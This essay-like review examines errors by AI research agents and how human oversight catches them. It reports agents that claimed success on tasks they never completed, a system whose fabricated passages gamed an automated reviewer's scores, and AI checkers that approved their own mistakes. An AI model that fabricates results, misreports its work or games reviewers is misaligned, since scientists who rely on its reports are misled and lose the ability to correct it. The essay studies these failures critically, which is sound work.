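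To generate new data, the system has to draw a new curve that must pass through only a few fixed points. Many curves do, and they differ in the bumps between the points. Real data have bumps, so the system has to add some to make the curve look realistic. If it adds the wrong ones, the curve still passes through every fixed point but contains details that nothing supports. Burger sees no sharp boundary between a realistic oddity and an invented one, because unusual values become gradually less probable.

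AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's system for modelling the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) recounts that the system's developers, when they introduced it in 2024, reported "hallucinated structures" in disordered stretches of proteins, which have no fixed shape. They also reported that low confidence scores can alert a user. A biologist who looks at the scores therefore gets a warning, unlike the reader of an invented reference.

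The harm depends on how scientists use the output. A system might propose a thousand protein sequences for a new drug, and a laboratory then makes and tests the most promising ones. If the system invented a property, the test will fail. Burger compares this to following a weak student's hunch, which wastes some time and money but doesn't lead to a false discovery. Screening can also discard a candidate that would have worked, and nobody will find out, but drug screening has always carried that risk.

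Generated data that replace measurements cannot be tested this way, because the test relies on them as evidence. Suppose 50 patients in the drug trial took the drug and 20 of them left early because of side effects. The 30 who stayed improved by 10 points on average and the 20 who left did not improve, so the true average is 6. If the agent fills the 20 gaps with values that resemble those of the patients who stayed, the average becomes about 10. The analysis also appears to include measurements from 50 patients when it has them from only 30. A better generator would not help, because its values would resemble the real ones even more closely.

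These numbers are invented, but biologists do fill gaps this way. In spatial transcriptomics, which maps where genes are active in a slice of tissue, measurements are often sparse, and models can fill in the missing ones. *From descriptive to generative*, a review of such models, warns that the signals they add may reflect quirks of the measurement as well as biology, and calls for independent validation before anyone interprets them as discoveries.

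Burger nevertheless argues that generated data can be safe if they are used only for the control group. He expects the system's errors to make the controls more varied, which would make real differences harder to detect but would not make false ones more common. This holds only if the errors do add variety. If the system produced controls more alike than real healthy people, false differences would become more common, because ordinary variation among patients would look like a disease. Burger does require that the generated data have no obvious bias, but a user would need real controls to check this.

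People do something similar innocently when they see a pattern in noise, and dishonestly when they fake data. A competent scientist with a missing measurement would normally leave the cell blank or mark the value as an estimate, but the reader of an AI-processed dataset may see only a complete table, with no sign of which values were missing. Most people would notice a hand with six fingers in a generated photograph, but Burger doubts that experts could easily tell a slightly invented molecular profile from an odd but real one. He gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often this happens.

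### Reports of work that was not done

In many research agents, a language model writes the report from a text that contains the plan, the code and any output the code returned. In the papers the model learned from, a result almost always follows the description of a method, so a sentence reporting a result is a likely continuation even if the code crashed. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) blames the surrounding software, which passes the agent's claims into the final report without checking them against the record. In one of Chen's examples, the report gave an accuracy of 94.3% when the results file contained 76.2%.

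Chen gave eight tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and instructed it to reflect on and criticize its own work. The tasks ranged from downloading a model and setting up a logging server to training an image model. The agent claimed success on all eight. Chen then checked MLflow, a program that records experiments, and found that none of the eight tasks had the finished run and files it should have produced.

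Chen calls this a hallucination rate of 100%, but the test can't establish that, because logging was optional and the agent may have done some of the work without recording it. When Chen required a record and checked it afterwards, two of the eight tasks failed, which Chen attributes to badly specified requirements. The full version of the framework also examined the requirements before any code ran, and it blocked one task at the start and verified the other seven. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's claim of success is worth little without a record, but it can't reliably show how often such claims are false. It also involved only one researcher, eight tasks and a model that is now old.

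The check confirms that a run finished and produced the right files, but it tests the numbers only if someone has specified a range for them in advance. A trial analysis with the treatment and placebo labels swapped would pass.

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a more capable system they built and what went wrong with it. The system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness, and tries to improve on the method, much as a new student would. The coding agent writes the experiments but is not allowed to run them. The surrounding software runs them and returns the results, so the agent cannot simply claim that an experiment took place.

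Even with this separation, Miyai and colleagues report risks including fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect, faulty interpretation of results, and text that games an automated reviewer's score. One such reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems. A good score from an automated reviewer therefore does not rule out fabricated passages.

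Work that an agent really has done can also fail to support its claim. Jr. AI Scientist treats a script as free of bugs if it produces a results file. It then revises the method for up to 50 rounds and stops at the first version that beats the original. Suppose that every revision is worthless but has a 5% chance of beating the original by luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one apparent improvement is

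1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The 5% figure is invented, and a large improvement would be hard to explain by luck. But readers can't judge whether luck explains a result unless they know how many versions failed, and few systems make that easy to find out. Ding and colleagues found that code was available for 83% of the 24 systems they examined, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

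Laboratory experiments do not prevent such errors if the AI system also interprets the measurements. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that in 2023 reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified its products.

Chemists use the term "dry-labbing" for writing up an experiment without doing it. People do this to avoid tedious work or to get a result they want. They would be unlikely to fake work on a logging server, because the next person to use it would notice at once. An AI system's false report of such routine work therefore differs from human fabrication mainly in where it occurs. People also try analyses until one succeeds, and an agent that does so differs from them mostly in how many attempts it can make in a night. In either case, the reader gets a fluent account of methods and results, and would have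 to open the logs to find the problem.

### Failures of perception beside expert skill

The trial agent may need to read a figure, such as a survival curve in an older paper whose data are not available. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of looking that this can require. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, dates from July 2026 and has 17 kinds of task with five images each. One task is to count separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Another is to follow a single rope through a tangle and list the labels along it. A program drew the geometry of each image, so the right answer is known exactly. An image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph.

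Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per image. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 9 of the 85 images (10.6%) and failed every image in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it leads most rankings in reasoning and coding. The people's high scores indicate that the image generator did not spoil the answers when it redrew the images.

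Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by how people look at things. The eye moves to one spot, the person forms a guess, and the eye moves again to check it. The models convert an image once into a fixed series of tokens and then reason about it in text. They could in principle attend to different parts of the image as the reasoning goes on, but their mistakes suggest that they do this badly:

- On the tasks that require following a path and listing what lies along it, they usually lost their place within the first step or two. No model completed a single path correctly.
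- On the counting tasks, they left out a larger share of the objects as the true number grew.
- On two tasks that ask which parts of a pair of images differ, they missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences, depending on the model and its settings. They rarely reported a difference that was not there.

More reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6% when its cost per image increased almost a hundredfold. It also scored 2.4% when given the question without the image.

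Zhang and colleagues also let three agents write and run image-analysis code, which raised the scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%. The code often failed on realistic textures, and the agents did not detect the failures. In one maze, an agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent examined an image of the route and accepted it. Having a system check its own work is of little use when the check requires the ability it lacks.

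These scores are not error rates for ordinary scientific figures. Zhang and colleagues chose shapes and positions that are hard to put into words, and models of the same generation score close to full marks on CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts. This contrast makes the failure hard to anticipate, because a scientist who has seen an agent read twenty charts correctly will probably trust it to count cells.

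People miss things too. Zhang and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays that found radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed. But someone who could not follow a rope across a photograph would know something was wrong with their eyesight and would tell the colleague relying on them. The reader of an agent's report sees a count in a table, or a statement that two scans show no change, and has no reason to look at the scans again.

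### Different answers to the same question

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives the answer "true" a probability of 70%, ten separate attempts will produce about seven "true" answers and three "false" answers, and all ten will agree about 3% of the time. At a probability of 99%, all ten will agree about 90% of the time.

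Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured this on 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and treated the published finding as the correct answer. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Both models are now old, and GPT-5 mini was the smaller version of its generation.

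GPT-5 mini was asked about each hypothesis ten times and was right 80% of the time. It was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%, so its answer changed for only about 13%. Cicek and colleagues emphasize that more than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer, and they advise managers to repeat important questions. Repetition would expose the 13% that varied, but about 70% of the wrong answers came from hypotheses that the model got wrong every time. Repeating those questions would only make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

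The consistent errors lean toward "true". GPT-5 mini nearly always gave that answer, so it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported. If s is the share of hypotheses that the research did support, overall accuracy cannot exceed s + 0.164(1 − s), which assumes perfect answers on all the supported ones. Since accuracy was 80%, s must be at least 0.76, and someone who answered "true" every time would have scored 76% or more. Cicek and colleagues credit the model with 60% after adjusting for chance, but this seems too generous because they use a coin flip as the baseline.

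The study included no human comparison, and predicting the results of marketing studies may be hard for anyone. Experts also contradict themselves when they judge the same case months apart. They seldom do so within minutes, because they remember what they said, whereas a model that starts each query afresh has no access to its earlier answer. Many people, including those who propose an effect, also tend to believe that it is real.

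The scientist with the trial summary sees one answer from one run. The two pages don't show whether the agent would have reached the same conclusion in nine more runs, or whether it would have found almost any drug promising.

### What newer models have changed

For some of these errors, researchers have measured an older and a newer model in the same way.

| Error | Older model | Newer model | Reported by |
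| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of generated references that are wholly invented | GPT-3.5: 55% | GPT-4: 18% | *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, citing a 2023 study |
| ActiveVision images solved without tools | Claude Opus 4.7: 4 of 85 | Claude Opus 4.8: 2 of 85 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Hypotheses for which the answer changed within ten attempts | GPT-3.5: 20% | GPT-5 mini: 13% | Cicek and colleagues |
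| Hypotheses answered wrongly all ten times | GPT-3.5: 13.9% | GPT-5 mini: 13.9% | Cicek and colleagues |

The later OpenAI model invented references far less often than the earlier one, but *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that improvement depended on the provider. The number of invented references in papers kept rising through 2025. This can happen even when error rates fall, because more authors now use these tools and the tools produce many more references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer AI research assistants, which search the web and insert citations automatically, may have contributed to the steep rise from mid-2024.

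A tool that copies references from a database can avoid inventing them but still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invention and harder to detect. A search for the title will not reveal it, so the scientist has to read the cited paper.

The difference between four and two images on ActiveVision is too small to count as a decline, but there is no sign of progress either. The models in that test predate the middle of July 2026, and later ones may do better. Agents using their own code varied much more. The one built on Claude Fable 5 solved 43 images, and the one built on Opus 4.8 solved 21. Better programming may therefore reduce these errors before the models get better at interpreting images.

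There is no comparable series for invented data or for false reports of completed work. Burger suspects that invented detail is inherent in systems that people want to be creative, while false reports seem easier to reduce, since software can reject a claim that no record supports.

Cicek and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini changed its answer less often than GPT-3.5 when asked the same question ten times, but was wrong all ten times just as often. A user who repeats a question to check an answer would therefore catch a smaller share of the newer model's errors.

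## The argument for requiring a scientist's approval

The usual response to such errors is to have a scientist approve an output before anyone acts on it. Pal and Mueller argue that this is necessary because automated research systems produce large amounts of work containing methodological errors and unsupported claims. Automated reviewers may reproduce the same errors and can't fully assess a result's importance or ethical consequences. Pal and Mueller also cite Holzinger and colleagues, who consider meaningful human oversight essential if AI is to support critical scientific decisions.

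The argument depends on five premises:

1. Some errors get past the AI system's own checks and those of other AI systems.
2. A qualified person's blind spots differ from the system's.
3. The person sees enough of the work to notice the error.
4. The person judges the output instead of deferring to it.
5. The person has the time and authority to stop the output.

If all five hold, requiring a scientist's approval should lower the rate of harmful errors among the outputs that people act on.

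Premise 1 is the reason the reviewer must be human. If a second AI system could find every error, a scientist would add only delay. Some evidence supports the premise. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. GPT-4 is old, but the much newer agent that drew a route through a hedge also approved its own mistake.

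The scientist stops an error only if premises 2 to 5 all hold for it. Suppose that each premise holds for 80% of errors, independently of the others. The scientist then stops about 41% of errors (0.8⁴). To stop 80%, each premise would have to hold for about 95% of errors. In practice the premises are probably not independent. For example, a scientist who is short of time is also more likely to defer to the system. If the premises tend to fail on the same errors, the scientist will stop more errors than this calculation suggests.

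The five premises concern only wrong outputs. The argument also assumes that the scientist rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones. Otherwise, requiring approval would not lower the error rate.

### What review does to 1,000 claims

Suppose an agent's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. The table compares no review with two reviewers, each of whom wrongly rejects 10% of the correct claims.

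| | No review | Reviewer catches a third of errors | Reviewer catches 80% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims stopped | 0 | about 17 | 40 |
| Right claims rejected | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Claims accepted | 1,000 | about 888 | 865 |
| Wrong claims among those accepted | 50 | about 33 | 10 |
| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

The conclusion holds for both reviewers, because both lower the error rate. But the weaker reviewer blocks almost six correct claims for every wrong one it blocks, while the stronger reviewer blocks between two and three.

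Decisions usually depend on several claims. If a summary contains 20 accepted claims and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 36% without review, 47% with the weaker reviewer and 79% with the stronger one.

These figures treat all errors as equally harmful, but the conclusion is about harmful errors. Suppose only 10 of the 50 wrong claims would change a decision, and the weaker reviewer catches 17 of the other 40 but none of these 10. The overall error rate still falls to 3.8%, but the share of accepted claims that are harmfully wrong rises slightly, from 1.0% to 1.1%. This could happen if a scientist notices misspelled drug names and wrong page numbers but has no reason to check how the agent excluded patients.

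### Whether reviewers have time and authority

An institution can test premise 5 more easily than the others, because it doesn't need to know which outputs are wrong to find out how much time reviewers have and what they are allowed to stop.

Scientists often have too little time to review work that AI systems produce in bulk. FARS, the system that Pal and Mueller studied, wrote 166 papers in about two and a half weeks. A scientist keeping pace with it, working 40 hours a week and doing nothing else, would have had about 36 minutes to review each paper and its code.

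Much of the discussion of time pressure comes from medicine. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a notice from a health information network, summarizes an article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from a scholar named Price that rushed health care leaves clinicians little room for careful oversight, especially where funding is poor. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes the same point about reviewers of banned Gmail accounts in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). These are informed opinions and do not measure how many errors time pressure lets through.

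If the stronger reviewer has time to check only half of the 1,000 claims, chosen at random, and accepts the rest unread, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%. About 3.2% of accepted claims are then wrong, close to the result for the weaker reviewer with unlimited time. A reviewer who knew where errors were likely could choose a better half to check, but non-human errors are harder to anticipate.

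Lack of authority has the same effect. If a department head overrules half of the stronger reviewer's rejections at random, the error rate is again 3.2%. Gaube and colleagues list permission to intervene as only one part of being able to act. The reviewer also needs the relevant skills, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to take responsibility. Even then, intervening may not be feasible because of the effort, money or loss of reputation involved. Gaube and colleagues also point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

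The scientist in the drug-trial case controls the budget and so has formal authority. But if a grant deadline is two days away, rejecting the summary causes problems immediately, while the harm from accepting a wrong one may not appear for a year. An article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, presented in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists authority to challenge a recommendation separately from the practical ability to intervene. A scientist may be entitled to stop an experiment, for example, but not learn about the problem until the laboratory work is under way.

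Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a single expensive decision, such as whether to fund a follow-up trial, and much less plausible for hundreds of papers or thousands of routine claims. The institution can largely control a reviewer's time and authority, unlike their blind spots, but both cost money. At ten minutes per claim, checking 1,000 claims takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The stronger reviewer would spend about four hours per error stopped.

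### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument for human approval is that someone must be accountable for the decision. If the follow-up harms patients, that person must explain why it went ahead and remedy what they can. An AI system can't answer to patients, a court or an employer in this way. On this view, a named scientist should approve the decision even if they never catch an error.

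A scientist's signature can both assign responsibility and reduce errors, so the arguments for these two purposes are easy to confuse. A journal can hold authors responsible for every reference without showing that this keeps fake references out, but it needs evidence about detection if it claims the rule does so. A scientist who expects blame for approving an unfounded experiment may review proposals more carefully, or may just reject more of everything, since people seldom blame a reviewer for rejecting a good idea.

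The main objection is that the person who signs may have had little control over what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in this case the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes,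 but the plant's design had given them incorrect information, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that night.

Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When an accident results from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, as Elish argues happened with Air France Flight 447 in 2009, only the pilot can officially have failed. A company that sells a research agent on condition that a qualified scientist checks every output puts its customers in much the same position. Any error that gets through counts as a failure of review, even if no reviewer could have seen it.

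One reply is that someone has to be accountable, and only people can be. Elish accepts this and objects only to blaming just the nearest operator when designers and managers had as much control or more. People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a computerized radiation machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software and had assigned responsibility to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Elish suspects that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident gets publicity before anyone has investigated it.

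Another reply is that a scientist reviewing a trial has more control than a pilot in an emergency, because the scientist can ask for the code and refuse to sign until it arrives. This reply is good when the information exists and the scientist can realistically refuse. It seems fair to blame a scientist who approved the summary without opening an easily accessible log of excluded patients. If the agent kept no log, the people who built or chose it had more control over the error and should answer for at least part of the harm.

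Answering for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. The scientist can owe patients an explanation and a prompt correction without being at fault. In practice, institutions may not make this distinction, particularly if the signature is the only record of who was involved.

### What current rules require

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and policing, and those in some products already covered by EU safety law. According to the text in *Article 14 Human Oversight*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety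 or fundamental rights. This purpose reflects the argument about reducing harm rather than the one about accountability.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. Its strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

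Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of this wording in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A duty to enable awareness is weaker than a duty to reduce over-reliance, and the provider does not control how many cases a hospital or laboratory gives each reviewer. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, object that Article 14 doesn't address how AI shapes the overseer's own judgement. In their experiments, misleading predictions made nurses assess patients much less accurately than they did without AI. Lack of effort did not explain the result, so awareness of the bias may do little to prevent such mistakes.

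These duties do not apply yet. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Even after those dates, Article 14 will not cover much scientific work. Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, exempts AI systems and models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research, according to the Act's explanatory text on the Future of Life Institute's website.

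An agent built only to analyse research data would therefore probably be exempt. A general-purpose agent would not be, but Article 14 would apply to it only if it counted as high-risk, and analysing an early drug trial is not one of the listed uses. In either case, the Act would probably not require the scientist in the follow-up case to approve the summary. (The follow-up trial itself would still need approval from an ethics committee.)

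Rules for researchers are based mainly on accountability. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research, first published in 2024, researchers are responsible for scientific output they produce with AI, and AI systems cannot be authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It expects authors to disclose their use of AI and to review the output carefully, because AI can produce text that sounds authoritative but is wrong, incomplete or biased.

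Under these rules, the human authors are responsible for a fabricated reference whether or not they noticed it. However, the rules do not guarantee that the fabrication will be detected or have consequences. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on nearly all of the papers with fabricated references.

### Green's criticism and a reply

Green criticizes governments more generally for requiring human oversight without checking that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and public agencies avoid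 responsibility when an algorithm causes harm.

If Green is right about false security, a review requirement could increase errors even when reviewers catch some of them. Suppose a laboratory would normally insist on an agent with an error rate of 5%, but accepts one with a rate of 8% because a scientist will check its work. If the scientist catches a third of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the right claims, then out of 1,000 claims, about 881 are accepted and 53 of those are wrong. That is an error rate of 6%, compared with 5% for the better agent without review.

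The numbers are invented, but people do treat human involvement as a reason for less concern. In a proposed policy, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) notes that people generally regard clinical decision tools as lower risk when a clinician stands between the tool and the patient. AMIA asks for the strictest regulatory scrutiny of tools that act without a clinician. But it does not consider the clinician sufficient, and it also calls for oversight at several other levels.

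Green proposes to shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A research institute could adopt the first part by testing its scientists on summaries with known errors before relying on their signatures. Green's survey concerned government decisions, and scientists who review work in their own field may do better than government officials, but an institute would have to test that too.

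Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control, and they cite Elish on overseers who become scapegoats. They respond that oversight has to be deliberate, with organizations assigning people to specific oversight roles, training them, and giving them the means to intervene. Price similarly advises hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, so that oversight does not set them up to fail or interfere with their other work.

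Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the drug-trial case, the scientist who reads the summary would provide real-time oversight. Someone else would provide systemic oversight by following the agent's performance across many trials, and a compliance officer would check that the laboratory meets its legal and contractual duties. The systemic layer could find errors that no single reviewer would notice. For example, a scientist might accept one unexplained exclusion of patients as reasonable, while someone following 30 trials could see that the agent keeps excluding patients with side effects. That person could also have the agent changed, which the scientist may have no power to do.

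Gaube and colleagues designed a template to help organizations plan these roles and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This matters because a second signature can appear to add safety without doing so.

Clear roles answer Elish's objection better than Green's. They make it easier to match blame to control, but a scientist with a well-defined role can still miss most errors. The trials of the template tested whether it helped people think through an oversight arrangement, but did not measure how many errors overseers caught. Gaube and colleagues say that evaluating oversight is an open problem, so Green's demand for evidence before adoption still stands.

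## Whether people and AI systems fail on different things

A laboratory could ask a second AI model to check the drug-trial summary instead of a scientist. The model would be cheaper and could read all of the agent's code in minutes. The reason to ask a person is that some errors get past other AI systems (premise 1) and a qualified person's blind spots differ from the agent's (premise 2). Both premises depend on how often two judges fail on the same item.

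### When two judges fail together

Suppose that an agent and a second judge answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a trial justifies a follow-up, and neither sees the other's answers. The agent fails on a share p₁ of the questions and the second judge on a share p₂. Let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and rises as more of them fall on the same questions. (If the two failure rates are equal, r is the same as the kappa described earlier.) Both judges fail on a share of questions equal to

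p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint failure rate expected by chance, and the second is the increase due to correlation. If the agent fails on 5% of questions and the second judge on 20%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. The square root is about 0.087, so an r of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.087, or about 2.6 percentage points, and raises the joint failure rate to 3.6%.

| Correlation r | Both fail, per 1,000 questions | Share of the agent's 50 errors on which the second judge is right |
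| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 36 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 45 | 10% |

The second judge is right on 80% of all questions in every row. But only the agent's errors matter for review, and when r is 0.3 the second judge is right on only 28% of those. In this example r can't exceed about 0.46, because at that point the second judge fails on all 50 of the agent's errors. The limit depends on the two failure rates, so an r measured on one task is only a rough guide to another.

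A less accurate judge can therefore be the better reviewer. For example, if a second model fails on 10% of questions and its r with the agent is 0.4, the two fail together on 3.1% of questions. If a scientist fails on 20% and has an r of 0.1 with the agent, those two fail together on only 1.9%. With r still at 0.1, the scientist would have to fail on about 40% of questions before the model became the better choice. These rates are invented, so the question is how large r is in practice, between two models and between a model and a person.

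### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This measure differs from r, which counts any joint failure. It is useful for review because when two judges give different wrong answers, their disagreement may lead someone to look again.

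On the first leaderboard, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. For the first leaderboard, the regression also implies that two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, even if they came from different developers.

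Some of this agreement may not come from a weakness the models share. A good exam question has a tempting wrong option, which might tempt people as well, and some official answers may be mistaken. The study did not compare the models with people on these questions. It did test using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. An AI reviewer that shares the trial agent's error would approve the summary for the same reason.

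Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r itself. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. A model counted as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average r between two models was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

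k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The nine models supplied about as much information as two independent ones. They all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the models came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

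Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks, which implies an r of about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours people, because the majority of the same 100 people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. The evidence for overlap among models is stronger, since r was 0.44 on a separate test that did not use these majorities.

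Adding more models helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were still worth only about two independent votes when they counted errors in the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, 3.5 votes for ten models. In that study, two models that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Choosing a different model evidently reduces the overlap, but much of it remains. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

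### Correlated forecasts

Deciding whether to fund a follow-up is partly forecasting, and some of the highest reported correlations between models' errors come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it did not fall when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

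This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Spiro did not measure individual people on the same questions, and subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the questions, half of which turn out to be "yes", and their answers scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, because the outcome accounts for nearly all of the variation. The 0.77 is therefore not suitable as r in the joint-failure formula. The three models are also old.

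Later work still finds that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to the best combinations of models because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a combination than a stronger but redundant one.

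Li and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced up to two members of small panels, swapping models ranked among the six most accurate for models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became more diverse, and the accuracy of their majority votes rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A laboratory that wants an AI reviewer should therefore look for one that makes different errors from its agent, which may not be the most accurate model. To identify one, it would need to compare their errors on tasks with known answers.

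### People and models share errors too

Premise 2 requires a low correlation between the scientist's errors and the agent's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because people and models both get unforeseeable outcomes wrong. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

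Byun and Wilder also worked out what this means for someone who does not know how good an AI system is, as is usual with a new research agent. Suppose that a scientist wants to predict the drug's true effect, θ. The scientist has an estimate H and the agent has an estimate A. Let δ be the lowest covariance between A and θ that the scientist considers possible, and let γ be the highest possible covariance between the errors of H and A. If the errors are normally distributed, a rule that gives the agent's estimate some fixed positive weight is certain to improve on the scientist's own estimate only if

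γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H).

The fraction is the share of the variation in the scientist's estimates that is noise. If half of that variation is noise and δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. If the errors are uncorrelated, γ is zero and any agent with some minimum skill will help. The more the errors overlap, the better the agent or the worse the scientist must be. If the scientist knew exactly how good the agent was, any new information in its estimate would help, even if their errors overlapped.

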